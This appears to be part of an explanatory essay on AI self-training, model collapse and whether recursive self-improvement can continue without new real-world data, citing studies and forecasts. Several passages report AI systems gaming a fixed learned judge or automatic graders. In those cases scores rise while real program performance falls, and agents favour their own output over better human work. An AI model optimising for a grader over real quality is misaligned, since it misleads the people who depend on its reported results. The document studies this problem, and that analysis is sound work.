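
Training normally adjusts the old model instead of building a new one, so Zₜ₊₁ depends on Zₜ directly as well as through the data. Wang and colleagues allow for this and get the same result, because the old model and the data it generates together contain no more information about X than the old model alone.

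If the loop includes an outside signal S, such as test results or new human text, the limit becomes

I(X; Zₜ₊₁) ≤ I(X; Zₜ) + I(X; S | Zₜ)

The last term is what the signal adds for a model that already has the information in Zₜ. Li, Sun and Deng point out that randomness alone adds nothing, but it produces varied answers that the signal can be used to select from.

They also trained a model to infer from a conversation what the user wanted and to judge whether a reply complied. They then trained it repeatedly on its own judgements, without any correct judgements to compare them with. It accepted fewer of the same replies after each round, until it rejected nearly all of them. Its individual criticisms still looked plausible, so nothing inside the training loop revealed that its standards had changed.

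The argument is valid, but Li, Sun and Deng go too far when they say it makes collapse a predicted outcome. The inequality allows the amount of information to stay the same. They reasonably add that limited samples and imperfect training usually lose some information. But less information doesn't have to mean lower scores, because a model may hold information it rarely uses, and training can teach it to use more of it.

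The inequality does not limit the learning of logical facts, so a program that has the rules of the counter game can become unbeatable by training on its own games. When a model already knows the rules of Python, an interpreter likewise adds mainly reliable computation, not information in Shannon's sense. The limit matters most for contingent facts. If a model's state has no information about the café's version of the game, more rounds of training on its own data will not add any.

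### Fifteen rounds of self-training

Wang and colleagues also tested the effects of prolonged self-training. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base for 15 rounds with each of six methods and measured its accuracy on mathematics problems it had not trained on. The scores below come from one set of problems, so they differ from the averages over seven tests.

| Method | What judged the answers | Best accuracy | Accuracy after 15 rounds |
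|---|---|---|---|
| Plain loop | The true answers | 43.0% (round 4) | 28.9% |
| Absolute Zero | A code interpreter | 48.3% (round 9) | 41.6% |
| R-Zero | A majority vote | 48.7% (round 9) | 44.3% |

The other three methods also improved, levelled off and then declined. The plain loop did the same when the researchers used a Llama model or switched to programming problems.

The information argument cannot explain all of these declines. The plain loop checked answers against the correct ones, and Absolute Zero used an interpreter, so neither was fully closed. R-Zero, which had no outside check, declined the least of the three.

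Wang and colleagues think the main cause is that the models' solutions became too similar. Suppose a model solves most geometry problems with coordinates and a few by symmetry. Most of its correct answers will then use coordinates, and training on them will make that method even more common. Eventually the model may stop trying symmetry and fail on problems that need it, even though every example it trained on was correct.

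Their measurements of the plain loop fit this explanation. At its peak, the model solved 75% of 500 problems at least once in eight attempts and found an average of 2.6 different correct solutions to each. By round 15, it solved 56% and found an average of 1.4. So training data can become less varied even when a verifier keeps errors out of it.

### Model collapse and the value of real data

*Model collapse* is the degradation that can occur when each generation of a model trains on text or images from the one before. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues made it widely known in a 2024 *Nature* paper. Their models first lost the rare parts of the original data, and then their output resembled that data less and less.

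Rare things disappear first, as a simple case shows. Suppose a word makes up one in 10,000 of all words, and a model produces a random sample of 10,000 words. There is a 37% chance that the word will not appear. If it doesn't, and the next model copies the frequencies in the sample, that model will give the word a probability of zero, and no later generation can recover it. A rarely mentioned fact can vanish in the same way. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proves a related result for data that follow a bell curve. Each generation estimates the spread of the data from a sample that already contains the previous generation's errors, so the errors grow faster and faster.

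These results depend on throwing away the real data. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) found that collapse did not occur when researchers kept the original data and added each generation's output to it. If each generation adds as much artificial data as there was real data at the start, the real share falls to a half after one generation, a third after two, and a tenth after nine, but every new model still trains on the original examples, which help correct it.

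*Strong Model Collapse* (2024) reports that collapse generally persists in mixed data unless the artificial share shrinks towards zero, and that larger models can suffer more. This is compatible with the result of *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* because a mixture can be worse than real data without leading to a steady decline. *Strong Model Collapse* compares a mixture with the same total amount of entirely real data, whereas *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* tests whether errors keep growing from one generation to the next.

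*Position* (2025) argues that much of the disagreement arises because researchers use "model collapse" to mean different things, and that keeping a fixed proportion of real data is enough to prevent collapse but isn't necessary. *The Deterministic Horizon* finds that even 1% real data changes the outcome, and that larger artificial samples are not a substitute for real data. So the 2024 result does not show that artificial data are always harmful. The danger is greatest when a model's unselected output replaces the only record of the world.

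### A model that improved using only its own problems

In October 2026, researchers at Google and Ulm University reported that models could improve without an interpreter, a search engine or any human-written problems. Sick, Hoyer and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Self-Training*, gave small Gemma 4 models only the names of topics, such as "Abstract Algebra". Training worked like this:

1. The model writes a question, an answer and the reasoning behind it.
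2. It solves the question again without seeing its earlier answer, and then solves a reworded version. The question stays in only if all three answers agree.
3. A copy of the model called the student tries the question several times. If it always gives the expected answer, the question is too easy and is of no further use.
4. A second copy, the teacher, sees the question together with the earlier answer and reasoning, while the student sees only the question. The student writes a response, and training moves its probabilities for each next token closer to the teacher's.

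The teacher's settings are a running average of the student's, which prevents one bad batch of questions from changing it much.

The table gives results for the smaller model, Gemma 4 E2B, on tests of general knowledge (MMLU), difficult science (GPQA) and school mathematics (GSM8K). The model either answered directly or reasoned step by step before answering.

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
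| MMLU, direct answers | 37.5% | 47.7% |
| GPQA, direct answers | 28.8% | 32.8% |
| MMLU, with reasoning | 69.9% | 71.1% |
| GPQA, with reasoning | 27.8% | 34.3% |
| GSM8K, with reasoning | 72.7% | 80.9% |

The larger E4B model also improved. With reasoning, its average score on four tests rose from 71.3% to 76.0%, slightly above the 75.3% it reached when the researchers used a similar method with human-written questions and solutions.

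Sick and colleagues nevertheless write that their method "can only amplify existing knowledge", and their results support this. The model's largest gain was on MMLU with direct answers, where it reached 47.7%. But the untrained model already scored 69.9% on the same test when it reasoned before answering, so it could already do much of what the training appeared to add.

In another experiment, the researchers turned off the checks on question quality and replaced three quarters of the answers with wrong ones. The trained model still scored 40.8% on MMLU with direct answers, compared with 37.5% before training. False answers can't have taught it the facts, so part of this gain must also come from something else, such as learning to use what it knew more consistently. When the researchers trained a model simply to copy the same answers, its score fell to 33.1%.

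However, a version of the model that practised general knowledge, common sense and school mathematics together got worse at harder mathematics, with its score on the MATH-500 test falling from 56.5% to 51.6%. The checks in step 2 test the model's answers for consistency rather than correctness, so an error it makes every time will pass.

### Whether training adds abilities or brings them out

Researchers disagree about whether the same limit applies to reinforcement learning with reliable verifiers. Yang Yue and colleagues argued in 2025 that this training mainly makes a model more likely to use reasoning it could already produce. Researchers test such claims by comparing *pass@1*, the chance that a model solves a problem in one attempt, with *pass@k*, the chance that it solves the problem at least once in k attempts. A model that succeeds on 2% of independent attempts has about an 87% chance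 of succeeding at least once in 100. If training raises pass@1 from 2% to 50%, the model becomes much more useful, but it may only have become more reliable at finding solutions it could already produce.

Wu and Raghunathan (2026), in *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, found gains that are harder to explain in this way. They trained a verifier that explains what is wrong with a solution. A model often can't find the flaw in a plausible solution, but it can when it also sees a correct one. They therefore trained the verifier, which saw only the faulty solution, to give the same criticism as a copy that saw both.

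They then trained a Qwen3-8B model that ordinary reinforcement learning could no longer improve to revise its solutions using the verifier's criticism. Its success rate on hard problems at the first attempt, before any criticism, rose from 36.7% to 47.7%. On the hardest group, which the original Qwen3-8B had failed in all 32 attempts, the rate rose from 10.7% to 14.7%. The same amount of additional ordinary reinforcement learning produced no gain.

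The range of the model's solutions did not narrow either. Over the first ten rounds of revision, the chance of finding at least one correct solution in several attempts generally rose. Revising a solution also worked better than making the same number of fresh attempts, except for the model trained only by ordinary reinforcement learning, which had never been trained to use criticism. Wu and Raghunathan conclude that criticism changes which solutions a model can find, not just how often it produces its most common ones.

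This is good evidence that the model can learn more after ordinary training plateaus. It doesn't show that the model created the new ability from nothing, because the verifier learned from reference solutions and the reward depended on whether the final answer matched the known one. A version in which the model criticised its own work, without reference solutions, improved almost as much on the first attempt, but it still used the known answers. Failing 32 times also doesn't show that the model was unable to solve a problem, since a model with a 1% chance of success on each attempt would fail all 32 about 72% of the time.

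The dispute depends partly on what "could already produce" means. A language model gives some probability, however tiny, to almost any text, including a proof nobody has found, so in that sense training never adds anything. AlphaZero's untrained network could also have played a perfect game of chess by luck, but nobody would say it already knew how to play.

A more useful test is whether the model could find the solution in a realistic number of attempts. Suppose a solution needs two ideas, and the model has a one in 1,000 chance of thinking of each. It will think of both about once in a million attempts. At eight attempts per round, reinforcement learning would need about 125,000 rounds to produce one success to reward. But if training on easier problems first raises the chance of one idea to a half, the model will find the full solution about once in 2,000 attempts. Training that only makes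 existing steps more common can thus lead to solutions that the original model would almost never have reached. Self-play built up AlphaZero's skill gradually in this way. For logical facts, the difference between amplifying an ability and adding one is therefore a matter of degree.

Contingent facts, such as dates, are different. Practice can make a model better at recalling a date it once read, or at inferring one from other things it read. If nothing it has read gives evidence about the date, it can only guess, and a vote among its guesses won't help.

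### Which designs improve, stall or degrade

The results so far suggest the following pattern.

| Design | Usual result | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| An exact verifier, with problems that keep changing as the system improves | Long improvement | Errors lose, and better play leads to new situations |
| An exact verifier, with increasingly repetitive solutions | Improvement, then decline | Rarer correct methods disappear |
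| A vote or other test of self-agreement | Early improvement, then a stall or decline | The model uses its knowledge better but keeps its consistent errors |
| A learned judge that nobody updates | Improvement, then often decline | The model finds answers that the judge overrates |
| Unselected output that replaces real data | Decline | Rare items vanish and errors build up |

Designers can often prevent a decline by stopping training early. Wang and colleagues fit a small language model to each round's data and measure how much worse it predicts the next round's. Like epiplexity, this difference is meant to show how much a limited learner could still learn from the data. They stop training when the difference is close to zero for two rounds in a row. For the six methods they tested, this rule gave an average accuracy of 46.3%, compared with 39.0% after all 15 rounds and 47.2% for the best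 possible stopping point.

Stopping prevents damage but doesn't produce further progress. When Wang and colleagues then gave their own system new problems from public collections, its average on the seven mathematics tests rose from 53.6% to 55.7%. They withheld the solutions, so the model had to write its own. The new problems helped by making it practise things that its own problems had not covered.

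A learned judge needs outside correction too. In another of Reddy and Karmakar's experiments, a model trained to score well with a fixed judge wrote programs that got steadily higher scores, but their performance when run fell by 90%. The researchers then ran a tenth of the programs during training and kept correcting the judge with the results. The final programs performed six times as well as those trained with the fixed judge. They also outperformed programs from an experiment where another language model supplied the corrections, so the benefit came from running the programs and not just from updating the judge.

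## Whether AI could keep improving without new data from the world

Reddy and Karmakar corrected their judge by running some of the programs it was rating, which required only a computer. An AI company could do the same without collecting anything from outside its data centre. Some people think AI systems that do research this way could become far more capable than human experts with little or no new data from the rest of the world.

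In 1965 I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity could design a machine better than itself, because designing machines is an intellectual activity. The new machine could then design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". Researchers now call the process *recursive self-improvement*.

Most current defenders of the idea allow for some outside data. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* describes a version in which AI systems first automate their own research, then invent a learning algorithm as efficient as a human's. They need only a little real-world data to confirm that the algorithm works.

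### Experiments that need only a computer

An engineer who wants to know whether a network learns faster with twice as many layers can train both versions and compare them. The code, the data and the random numbers together determine the result, much as arithmetic determines the factors of 2,021, but nobody knows a quicker way to find it than to do the training. For a reasoner with limited computing power, the result is an observation, and it can be as surprising as one made through a telescope. Other results, such as how long a program takes to run on a particular chip, depend on facts about the physical world.

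An AI system that does research in a data centre is therefore not cut off from new data, because it can observe programs, networks and its own chips as often as its computing power allows. But it can't observe patients, customers or the weather unless someone connects it to them. Without that connection, the data processing inequality implies that more training runs can't give it any information about them beyond what its stored data already contain.

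A system that could predict the results of its experiments would need to run fewer of them. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested how well models can do this. They gave each model descriptions of 1,173 AI experiments, along with the scores of earlier experiments in the same series, and asked it to predict each experiment's score. Guessing that each score would match the previous one gave an average error of about 0.61 on their scale. They also repeated 24 experiments nine times each with new random numbers, and the scores varied enough that even a perfect forecaster would have an error of at least 0.21.

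Models have closed about half of the gap between those two figures. If the trend continues, they will close 90% of it by about October 2030. Good predictions let a researcher save computing power for the experiments whose results are uncertain, but she still has to run those because they would teach her the most.

Jaffe and Sherburn also tried making a model think more per experiment. They kept Claude Opus 5.0 writing while its experiments ran, up to at least 200,000 tokens at a time. It became an estimated 1.38 times as efficient with computing power, but the 95% interval ran from 0.86 to 2.18, so the extra thinking may not have helped.

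### How fast the loop could turn

Economists often model self-improvement with the equation

dA/dt = kAʳ

where A is some measure of an AI system's capability, k is a constant, and r says how strongly the rate of improvement depends on capability. If r is 1, growth is exponential. If r is above 1, A becomes infinite at a definite date, which mathematicians call a singularity.

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), by the philosopher Toby Ord, objects that this treats improvement as continuous. In practice, an AI system has to finish building its successor before the successor can help. Ord therefore models growth in steps:

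Aₙ₊₁ = Aₙ + f(Aₙ)

Aₙ is capability after n rounds of improvement, and f(Aₙ) is the gain from the next round. The time each round takes is the *generation time*. Capability can become infinite by a given date only if infinitely many rounds fit in before it, so the generation time must shrink towards zero fast enough that the total time stays finite.

Ray Solomonoff described such a case in 1985. Suppose AIs that do research double the speed of computers, including the ones they run on. If the first doubling takes two years, the second takes one year, the third six months, and so on. Infinitely many doublings would then take four years.

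Nobody expects this to happen literally, and Ord thinks generation times will reach a floor. Redesigning the software through which a model uses its tools can take seconds, improving a model's main training takes months, and finding a successor to the process that prints today's most advanced chips could take decades. If each round made a system 50% more capable and took three months, its capability would grow about fivefold a year. If each round also required a year-long test, capability would grow less than 50% a year, no matter how clever the system was.

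So the need for slow tests can limit the speed of self-improvement without stopping it. Ord also thinks a shortage of training data could stop it early, because existing data lack much of what a system would need to know in many fields. But he warns that even a simple tenfold speed-up would produce a decade of progress each year.

### AI systems that do AI research

In the main test in *TasteVal*, models designed experiments for eight AI research problems, such as how to choose training data. A separate model wrote and ran the code, so their programming skill mattered less. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts to work under the same conditions and compared each model with the best expert attempt on each problem.

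Claude Opus 5.5 used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the experts' best attempts, equivalent to reaching in about 17 hours a score that took an expert 40 hours. The 95% interval, from 1.15 to 4.37, is wide because results differed greatly between problems. The average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert. Models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, but the quality of their final results has doubled only about every 15 months, with no sign of speeding up.

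METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, spent three months inside Anthropic. It concluded that the company was progressing twice as fast on well-defined tasks as a year earlier, and that most of the acceleration was probably due to the company's use of AI (cited in Patel, 2026, *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*).

AI companies can measure some of this progress without consulting the outside world. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* says the company tracks how well its models predict data excluded from their training. Their prediction error, or loss, was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and has now fallen below 0.8. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that it has fallen about seven times faster since February 2026 than before. But the test data come from OpenAI's own code,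 and more computing power or better training data could also explain the change.

Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast about AI, changed his mind in November 2026 because of evidence like this. Earlier that year, he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030.

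The year's results in mathematics influenced Patel most. Critics say that AI systems are good at solving well-defined problems but have not shown that they can ask deep questions or start new fields. Patel replies that this matters less in AI research than in mathematics. Mathematicians want to understand why something is true, whereas an AI company can use any change that makes training more efficient, even if no one knows why it works.

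This is a good argument that AI systems could improve at AI research inside a data centre. To show that they could also become experts in every field, Patel must also claim that better learning algorithms would make up for missing data.

### Learning more from less

People need far less text than language models do. According to Dwarkesh Podcast's *The data black hole at the center of AI*, a person takes in roughly 200 million tokens of language before adulthood, while leading models train on tens or hundreds of trillions, at least 50,000 times as much. Transformer reports that optimists such as Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, take human learning as proof that much more efficient algorithms are possible. A teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours.

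The comparison is a little unfair to the models. The teenager has spent about 16 years moving among solid objects, and she was born with useful expectations from evolution. Her 20 hours show that a prepared learner can pick up a new skill quickly, but not that a learner can become prepared without a lot of data.

In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) tried to find out how much past progress came from data. They trained small models with different combinations of public datasets and training methods from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better models and methods made it 3.7 times as efficient.

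Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, argues that this evidence counts against the sceptics, though it seems to favour them. He says the datasets improved mainly because researchers found better ways to filter text and generate artificial text, which AI systems could learn to do. If so, much of the gain came from making better use of existing records. However, the later datasets also drew on broader collections of web pages, which may explain some of the gain. An experiment that kept the raw text fixed and changed only the filtering would separate the two effects.

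Optimists also expect skills to carry over from one field to another. Davidson argues that if a system had quickly learned law, computer games and drug discovery, it would probably have found a general way of learning. Patel points out that the *transformer*, the network design behind today's language models, also works for images, though researchers invented it for translation.

Recent models provide some support for the idea that AI could keep improving without new data from the world. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports that Claude Fable 5.2 can control robots on tasks it was never explicitly trained to do. It scored 64.9% on a test with a simulated two-armed robot, compared with 27.6% for Fable 5.1. This suggests that not every skill needs its own practice. But the test doesn't measure how much worse a model would do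 with real objects, which can slip or bend in ways the simulator leaves out.

### Skills that need practice in the world

In 2008 Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, used the word "thinkism" for the belief that intelligence alone could solve problems such as ageing. He argued that biologists would still need to experiment on living things, and that greater intelligence would not make the cells in those experiments age faster.

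In 2017, François Chollet, who later created the ARC-AGI puzzles, argued against an intelligence explosion. He thought that intelligence is always adapted to particular problems and surroundings, so a brain can't become generally brilliant on its own. He also pointed out that science already improves itself, since scientists use its results to make better instruments, yet its progress has been roughly steady despite huge growth in the number of scientists. The many AI proofs in 2026 make it harder to treat steady progress as a law, though mathematics doesn't depend on slow experiments, such as waiting for cells to age.

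*The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed 2026), by a former researcher at the policy institute GovAI, gives the most developed recent version of the objection. Reed argues that nobody becomes good at most things without practice, and that AI companies lack the data for models to practice on. The internet has many finished programs, but for most other work it has only descriptions and advice. Reed compares this to training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of games. He gives the example of Dominion, a card game that Claude could write about persuasively but didn't play very well. A more efficient learner wouldn't solve the problem if the data it needs don't exist.

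Reed gives two reasons why simulation can't replace practice. One is that automated researchers would have no reliable way to tell whether they were improving. He cites evidence that software maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a programming test. A system that trained only against such graders might keep getting higher scores without getting better at the job. Economists call this kind of failure Goodhart's law, which gives the essay its title.

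His other reason draws on the economist Friedrich Hayek. What people want often becomes clear only when they choose what to buy, so even a perfect simulator would lack that information until they did. One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* describes how Fable 5.2, asked to start a business, considered 22 ideas and designed a newsletter telling equipment sellers about upcoming park and water projects. It read the public agendas of 201 local governments to write the first issues. But Fable can only find out whether anyone will pay for the newsletter by offering it to customers.

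Reed's claim about customers is well supported. His claim about skills is weaker, because he underestimates how much a model can learn from descriptions. For example, about one in nine of GPT-6.2's protein designs worked, so a reasoner cut off from new data can have useful skill before it practises, even if it needs practice to become an expert.

Transformer's interviews suggest that the two sides disagree less than they seem to. Reed imagines every employee of TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker, wearing a camera and narrating the job. He thinks recording enough to begin would take months, and that the first attempt to train on the recordings would fail. Davidson answers that "the market economy will find a way", and AI companies already spend billions of dollars a year on outside data. This supports the view that companies will obtain new data quickly, but it doesn't show that AI systems can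 do without it.

### Research with no score to raise

AI research may be less self-contained than the *TasteVal* results suggest. Jaffe and Sherburn designed their problems to have fast, reliable scores. When they hid the scoring method on four of the problems, Claude Opus 5.0's efficiency relative to the experts fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and an older model's fell by a similar proportion. With only four problems, the drops could be due to chance. The comparison also puts the models at a disadvantage, because the experts had been able to see their scores.

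None of the 540 model submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a component new to the literature. This is limited evidence about what models can do, because none of the experts' submissions contained one either. Researchers can apparently do well on these problems by combining and adjusting known methods.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested AI agents without giving them a score to raise. They gave the agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, then asked researchers who had written those papers to review the agents' work, a method they called *shadow evaluation*. One question was about the personalities that language models can take on, and the other was about how a network like TabPFN could detect that its data had changed. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on the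 model, and additional computing power for experiments.

The agents searched the literature, fixed technical faults and ran hundreds of experiments. But the reviewers gave their papers a 2 and a 1 on a scale from 1 to 6, both clear rejections. The agent working on personalities had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent tried a few signals from inside the network, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal was useful, which its reviewer called "proof by example".

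These agents could have collected more data, since both left more than half of their model budget unspent. They were bad at judging when they had enough evidence, and responded to criticism by adding caveats instead of trying something else. An AI reviewer that the agents could consult rejected every draft. The rejections alone are no evidence that it can recognise good work, because a reviewer that rejected everything regardless of quality would have done the same. They therefore don't show that it could train better researchers.

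Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. Anthropic has since released stronger models than Opus 4.8, but when Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol, nearly all the same problems appeared.

Newer models did better in a test by the research group Epoch AI, which gives them work that its own staff do, such as graphic design and planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that the leaders in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that Fable 5.2 averaged about 82%, though none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of employees. In research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and keep their first attempts, and they preferred their own output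 to better human work. A system with that preference would be a poor judge of its own training data.

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan, who worked on the shadow evaluations, described a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). The Epoch scores show that models can also improve quickly on work that people have to grade by hand. But those grades are new data from outside the computer, and people produce them much more slowly than an interpreter runs programs.

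### Where each field can run its tests

How much an isolated data centre could achieve depends on the field.

| Field | How people test an idea | Can a data centre run the test? | Typical time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | A program checks the proof | Yes | Seconds to hours |
| Software | Engineers run the program, then people use it | Yes, except for the users | Seconds to months |
| Chip design | Engineers simulate the chip, then make and measure it | Only the simulation | Hours to simulate, months to make |
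| Medicine | Patients take the drug in a trial | No | Years |
| Social policy | A government tries the policy and compares outcomes | No | Years |

AI's progress so far fits this order reasonably well. Patel, in *Grant Sanderson*, says AI has advanced faster in mathematics than in any other field.

Chip design matters especially for self-improvement because AI systems run on chips. Engineers can simulate a circuit accurately because they know a great deal about its components, but they learned this by making and measuring earlier components. A new manufacturing process may depend on materials that nobody has measured well enough to simulate.

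Medical trials can't run faster than the body responds to treatment. Transformer notes that a trial of a drug that slows ageing might have to run for 60 years. Better reasoning could help researchers choose which drugs to try, or find an early sign in the blood that predicts the final result. But they would still need to follow some patients long enough to learn whether that sign is reliable.

The effects of social policy are also hard to predict because people change their behaviour in response to a policy and to one another. A government can sometimes introduce a policy in randomly chosen towns, but it can't randomly assign a tax system to half of a country's economy and leave the other half unaffected. Even decades of data may fit several explanations, as in the example of video games and playground aggression.

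Fast tests can also mislead. Patel points out in *Terence Tao* that Copernicus's model, with its circular orbits around the sun, predicted the planets less accurately than Ptolemy's Earth-centred model. A system that kept whichever theory predicted most accurately would have kept Ptolemy's.

### What could settle the disagreement

Two people who know this evidence well give different forecasts in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). Ege Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, while Daniel Kokotajlo, an author of the scenario *AI 2027*, puts the chance above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

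Much of the disagreement over data is about how far skills transfer. Researchers could test this by leaving one field out of a model's training and measuring how many examples from that field it needs to reach expert level. Patel suggests measuring how quickly an AI system masters a video game it has never seen. He also suggests a version of Hassabis's test that allows only text from before 1700. That test could show whether a system can invent general relativity, but not whether it can tell that the theory is true, because astronomers had not noticed the problem with Mercury's orbit by then.

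People also disagree about how good simulations can become. In fields such as robotics, engineers can test this by training a system in a simulator and then trying it on real machines. If performance drops sharply, the simulator has left out something important. If a few hours of real practice make up the difference, the optimists are right that simulation can supply most of the training. Self-driving cars are a discouraging precedent. Transformer cites a case study by Narayanan and Kapoor in which they followed a development loop similar to AlphaZero's, but took decades instead of hours because safety limited the speed of each round.

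The remaining dispute is over how few real tests a very capable reasoner would need. Suppose exactly one of 1,000 drugs works, and each is equally likely to be the one. A yes-or-no test provides at most one bit of information, so even a perfect reasoner needs about ten tests to find it. Ten are enough only if each test can cover half of the remaining drugs. If she has to test them one at a time, she will need about 500 tests on average. Better use of old data might shorten the list to 100 drugs before she starts, which would cut the average to about 50. If each test takes two years, running 50 one after another would still take about a century, so she would do better to run many at the same time.
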